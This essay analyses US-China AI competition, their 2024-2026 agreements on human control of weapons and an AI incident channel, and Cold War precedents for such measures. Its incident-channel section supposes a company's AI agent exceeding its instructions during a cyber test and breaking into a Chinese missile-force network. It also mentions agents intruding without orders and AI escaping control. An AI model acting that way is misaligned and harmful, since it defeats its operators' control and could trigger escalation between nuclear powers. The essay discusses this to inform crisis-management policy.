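Countries also have economic reasons to move quickly. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country that quietly used AI to bring fusion power to the grid or build a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". Such a lead would make a country very rich, but Fearon argues that wealth does not give it control over a nuclear-armed country.

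The strongest reason for the United States to race is to avoid falling far behind China. A moderate lead protects the United States without giving China a clear reason to attack, since China's prospects would decline only slowly. Permanent dominance is a much weaker reason to race. If racing can achieve it, China has good reason to stop the race by force, and if racing cannot, the main reason to accept the extra danger disappears.

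### Whether speed would shorten the danger

The near-term instability hypothesis raises the question of whether a faster race would shorten the dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it might. In the RAND collection, she argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do. Faster and more open development could give both governments a clearer picture of each other's capabilities, and AGI might later help them predict each other's behaviour. Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because racing companies and countries take shortcuts on safety and security.

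Kreps's argument depends on openness, but the race is becoming more secretive as companies keep their strongest models internal. If development were fast and secret, each government would have less time to learn what the other has built. Brundage's concern therefore fits the present race better, although slow, secret development would also leave each government uncertain.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technologies since the 1980s, argues that the near term is less predictable than the long term. One possible reason is that near-term stability could depend on the order in which new capabilities arrive. If AI that finds hidden missiles arrived two years before AI that designs convincing decoys, those two years could be very dangerous, but if the decoys came first, there might be no crisis. Decades later, both countries would probably have both technologies regardless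 of which came first, though this would not guarantee a stable relationship between the two countries.

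## US-China agreements and talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Neither government controls the order in which new AI capabilities arrive, but they can agree in advance how to behave when something goes wrong. Since 2024 they have said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI, and agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has promised to build less. These talks are an early test of whether two rivals can arrange stability without first going through years of crises.

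### From Lima to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that China's later statements about human control echo this wording.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover software used to judge whether an attack is under way, conventional weapons, or cyber operations. Because it is a political statement, either government could drop it without breaking a treaty. Perry World House points out that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

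The next agreement came almost two years later. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called that month's discussion the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The talks began among finance and trade officials, although the most dangerous incidents would involve armed forces.

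Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. They also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject.

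The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" need not involve superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, the matching Chinese passage, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless, but officials on both ends of the channel will need to agree on what they have to report.

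In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare how they review advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again nine days later, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, this is the broadest promise so far because it also covers conventional war.

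China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention that promise, the AI dialogue or the incident channel in its account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It did report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, neither government appears to have published procedures for the incident channel. It is unclear whether the AI talks planned for November took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting.

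### What each side promised

The two governments' accounts of September match closely, apart from the name of the technology. Their accounts of November do not.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On "SI", next round by November | On "AI", next round in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
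| AI safety (November) | Compare tests of advanced models before release | Communicate more about AI's security risks |
| Human control (November) | A human involved in any major military operation | AI always under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

Bessent's wording allows extensive automation. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike, or by switching on a system that then picks hundreds of targets. An automated response to a cyberattack might not count as "major", even though it could start a larger fight. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

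China's wording is broader and commits it to even less. Keeping AI "under human control" could refer to a weapon, a chatbot or a future superintelligence. Lonergan adds that Beijing worries AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so it may partly have domestic AI in mind.

None of these agreements limits what either country can build, and none includes verification or enforcement. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a single software setting, which a country could change soon after inspectors left.

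### How an incident channel might work

Lonergan classes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. These measures do not change the balance of power, whereas arms control restricts weapons or their use. Lonergan thinks the Cold War record can help in judging their prospects, although both the politics and the technology have changed.

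The closest Cold War precedent is a 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side had to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war, and of signs of interference with missile warning systems and their communications. In 1972 the two governments also agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. These rules gave captains a shared idea of what counted as dangerous behaviour, though they did not shrink either fleet.

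AI incidents are harder to report than collisions at sea. Both captains know when their ships have collided, but a government may not know that an AI agent from its own country has broken into a foreign network. If the agent belongs to a private company, the company has to discover the break-in and tell the government before the government can report it.

An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). With a working channel, such an incident might go as follows:

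1. During a cyber test, an American company's agent exceeds its instructions and enters a computer that carries messages for China's missile force.
2. Chinese defenders notice the intrusion. Their software may block it or strike back automatically.
3. The company realises what has happened and tells the US government.
4. Washington tells Beijing that nobody ordered the intrusion, and explains how to shut the agent out.
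5. Chinese officers check these details against their own records before deciding whether to raise the alert level.

If the Chinese defenders notice the agent before the company does, Beijing has to ask Washington whether it is American, and Washington might honestly answer that it does not know yet. That answer could still help if it persuaded Beijing to wait.

A message's content matters as well as its speed, because a real attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose Chinese officers find the intruder during a crisis over Taiwan and therefore put the chance of an attack at 19 percent, as in the earlier example of planted code. If Washington would send a denial in 80 percent of innocent cases and in 40 percent of cases where it was about to attack, a denial should lower their estimate only to about 11 percent.

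Suppose the message also lists every computer the agent entered and explains how to remove it. If Washington would still send this in 80 percent of innocent cases but in only 4 percent of real attacks, the estimate should fall to about 1 percent. This message is more useful, but it may teach China how American hacking tools work, so intelligence agencies would probably resist sending it.

China's record with hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

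Written messages that need no immediate reply would avoid part of this problem. If an American system had caused the incident, Beijing would only have to read the explanation. Written messages would help less if the system were Chinese, because someone in Beijing would have to admit a fault before the leadership had agreed on what to say. Practice might help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Regular test messages about minor incidents would be one way to build that habit.

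### What American and Chinese experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the Washington summit. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

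These rules would still let a person order an attack on the other side's nuclear command. If both countries followed them reliably, an intrusion into nuclear command would also be more alarming, because it would more likely be deliberate. A ban on autonomous attacks therefore works better alongside a hotline for reporting malfunctions. A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command would be even more reassuring, but each side would lose a source of intelligence and neither could be sure that the other was complying.

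Jiang's shared definition may be the most useful of these ideas, because the two governments could now use the same words to justify very different levels of automation. But it would be hard to negotiate, because the Pentagon resists the phrase "human control" and China is vague about which weapons it means.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry handles military AI alongside nuclear weapons in its arms control department, while several US agencies, including the State Department and the Pentagon, share responsibility for it. Trade officials can agree that a channel should exist, but they cannot require a missile force or a cyber command to use it.

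Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. Traditional nuclear diplomacy is going badly. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document a few months after New START expired. But concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, so Perry World House has started a project to find measures that leaders in both Beijing and Washington might accept.

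One objection to an agreement is that AI changes too fast for diplomats. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern systems that stay in flux for years rather than months. That argument is weaker if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for new models. Another objection is that private companies, not governments, develop most of the technology. But commercial testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing secret military programmes. Using these standards fits Bessent's plan to compare tests and may be the easiest place to start.

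### Why Beijing may hide and Washington may refuse limits

Sceptics doubt that China will be open while it is weaker. A smaller force depends more on secrecy, and an honest account of how China uses AI in early warning could show an attacker where the gaps are. The Soviet Union reasoned similarly in 1955, when it was far behind in nuclear weapons and rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights as spying. China's refusal to join disarmament talks fits this pattern.

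Weakness cannot be the whole explanation. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, even though Russia had many times more warheads. China seems able to accept some transparency with a stronger country when political relations are good. Disputes over Taiwan and trade ended its 2024 dialogue with Washington, which also suggests that politics matters as much as the military balance.

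Tong Zhao's account of Chinese nuclear thinking points to a gap in perceptions between the two governments. If Chinese leaders believe that apparent weakness invites American pressure, they will think it dangerous to admit any weakness. American officials see a secretive government adding warheads quickly and may conclude that it is becoming more aggressive. Their response can then confirm Chinese leaders' fears. A hotline can help correct a mistake about a single event, but it cannot close this gap because the gap concerns what each side ultimately wants.

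The United States has its own reasons to refuse limits. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). When Trump agreed to the incident channel that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports.

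China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Each government is asking for what would burden it least. Global rules might slow the leader more than the follower, while transparency would help the leader learn how far behind the follower is.

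The wider rivalry makes concessions harder. China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. The United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly arguing that AI could escape control or spread improperly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warmth between the two leaders but unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

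### Whether agreements have to wait for parity

The Cold War suggests that rivals can improve communication long before their arsenals are equal, but usually accept limits on weapons later. The United States had between five and eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two countries set up their hotline in 1963, and roughly twice as many when they first limited missile defences and long-range missile launchers in 1972. The American lead over China today is about six to one, which is closer to the 1963 ratio.

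The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an exception, because it restricted nuclear testing well before parity. But each side could detect most of the forbidden tests without inspectors, and both continued testing underground. An early limit on military AI would probably need to be similarly easy to monitor and acceptable to the leading country, and neither government has proposed one so far.

A single rivalry is weak evidence, and parity is much harder to define for AI than for warheads. China trails the United States in AI models and computing power but leads in cheap drones. If the two governments wait for parity, they may disagree about when they have reached it.

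Fear of a shared danger may better predict when the two countries can cooperate, as Root's model of sabotage suggests. Both have reason to worry about an AI agent that breaks into military networks without orders, whichever country has the better models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) similarly reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. This would explain why an incident channel was easier to agree on than any limit.

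Before the two sides reach parity, the talks can therefore reduce the danger that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. They have probably reduced it only slightly so far, because the channel has no published procedures and Chinese officials have ignored American calls before. The talks do not yet address Chinese fears that American AI will find China's missiles, or the arms building that those fears encourage. Neither side has much reason to accept a limit on tracking software now, because it would require the United States to give up an advantage, and checking compliance would probably require both sides to reveal secret systems.

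The channel would be moving from announcement to practice if the two militaries signed their memorandum and each government named an office that answers day and night. The two sides would also exchange regular test messages and agree on which incidents to report. The best evidence would be a prompt and accurate message about an incident that embarrassed the sender.
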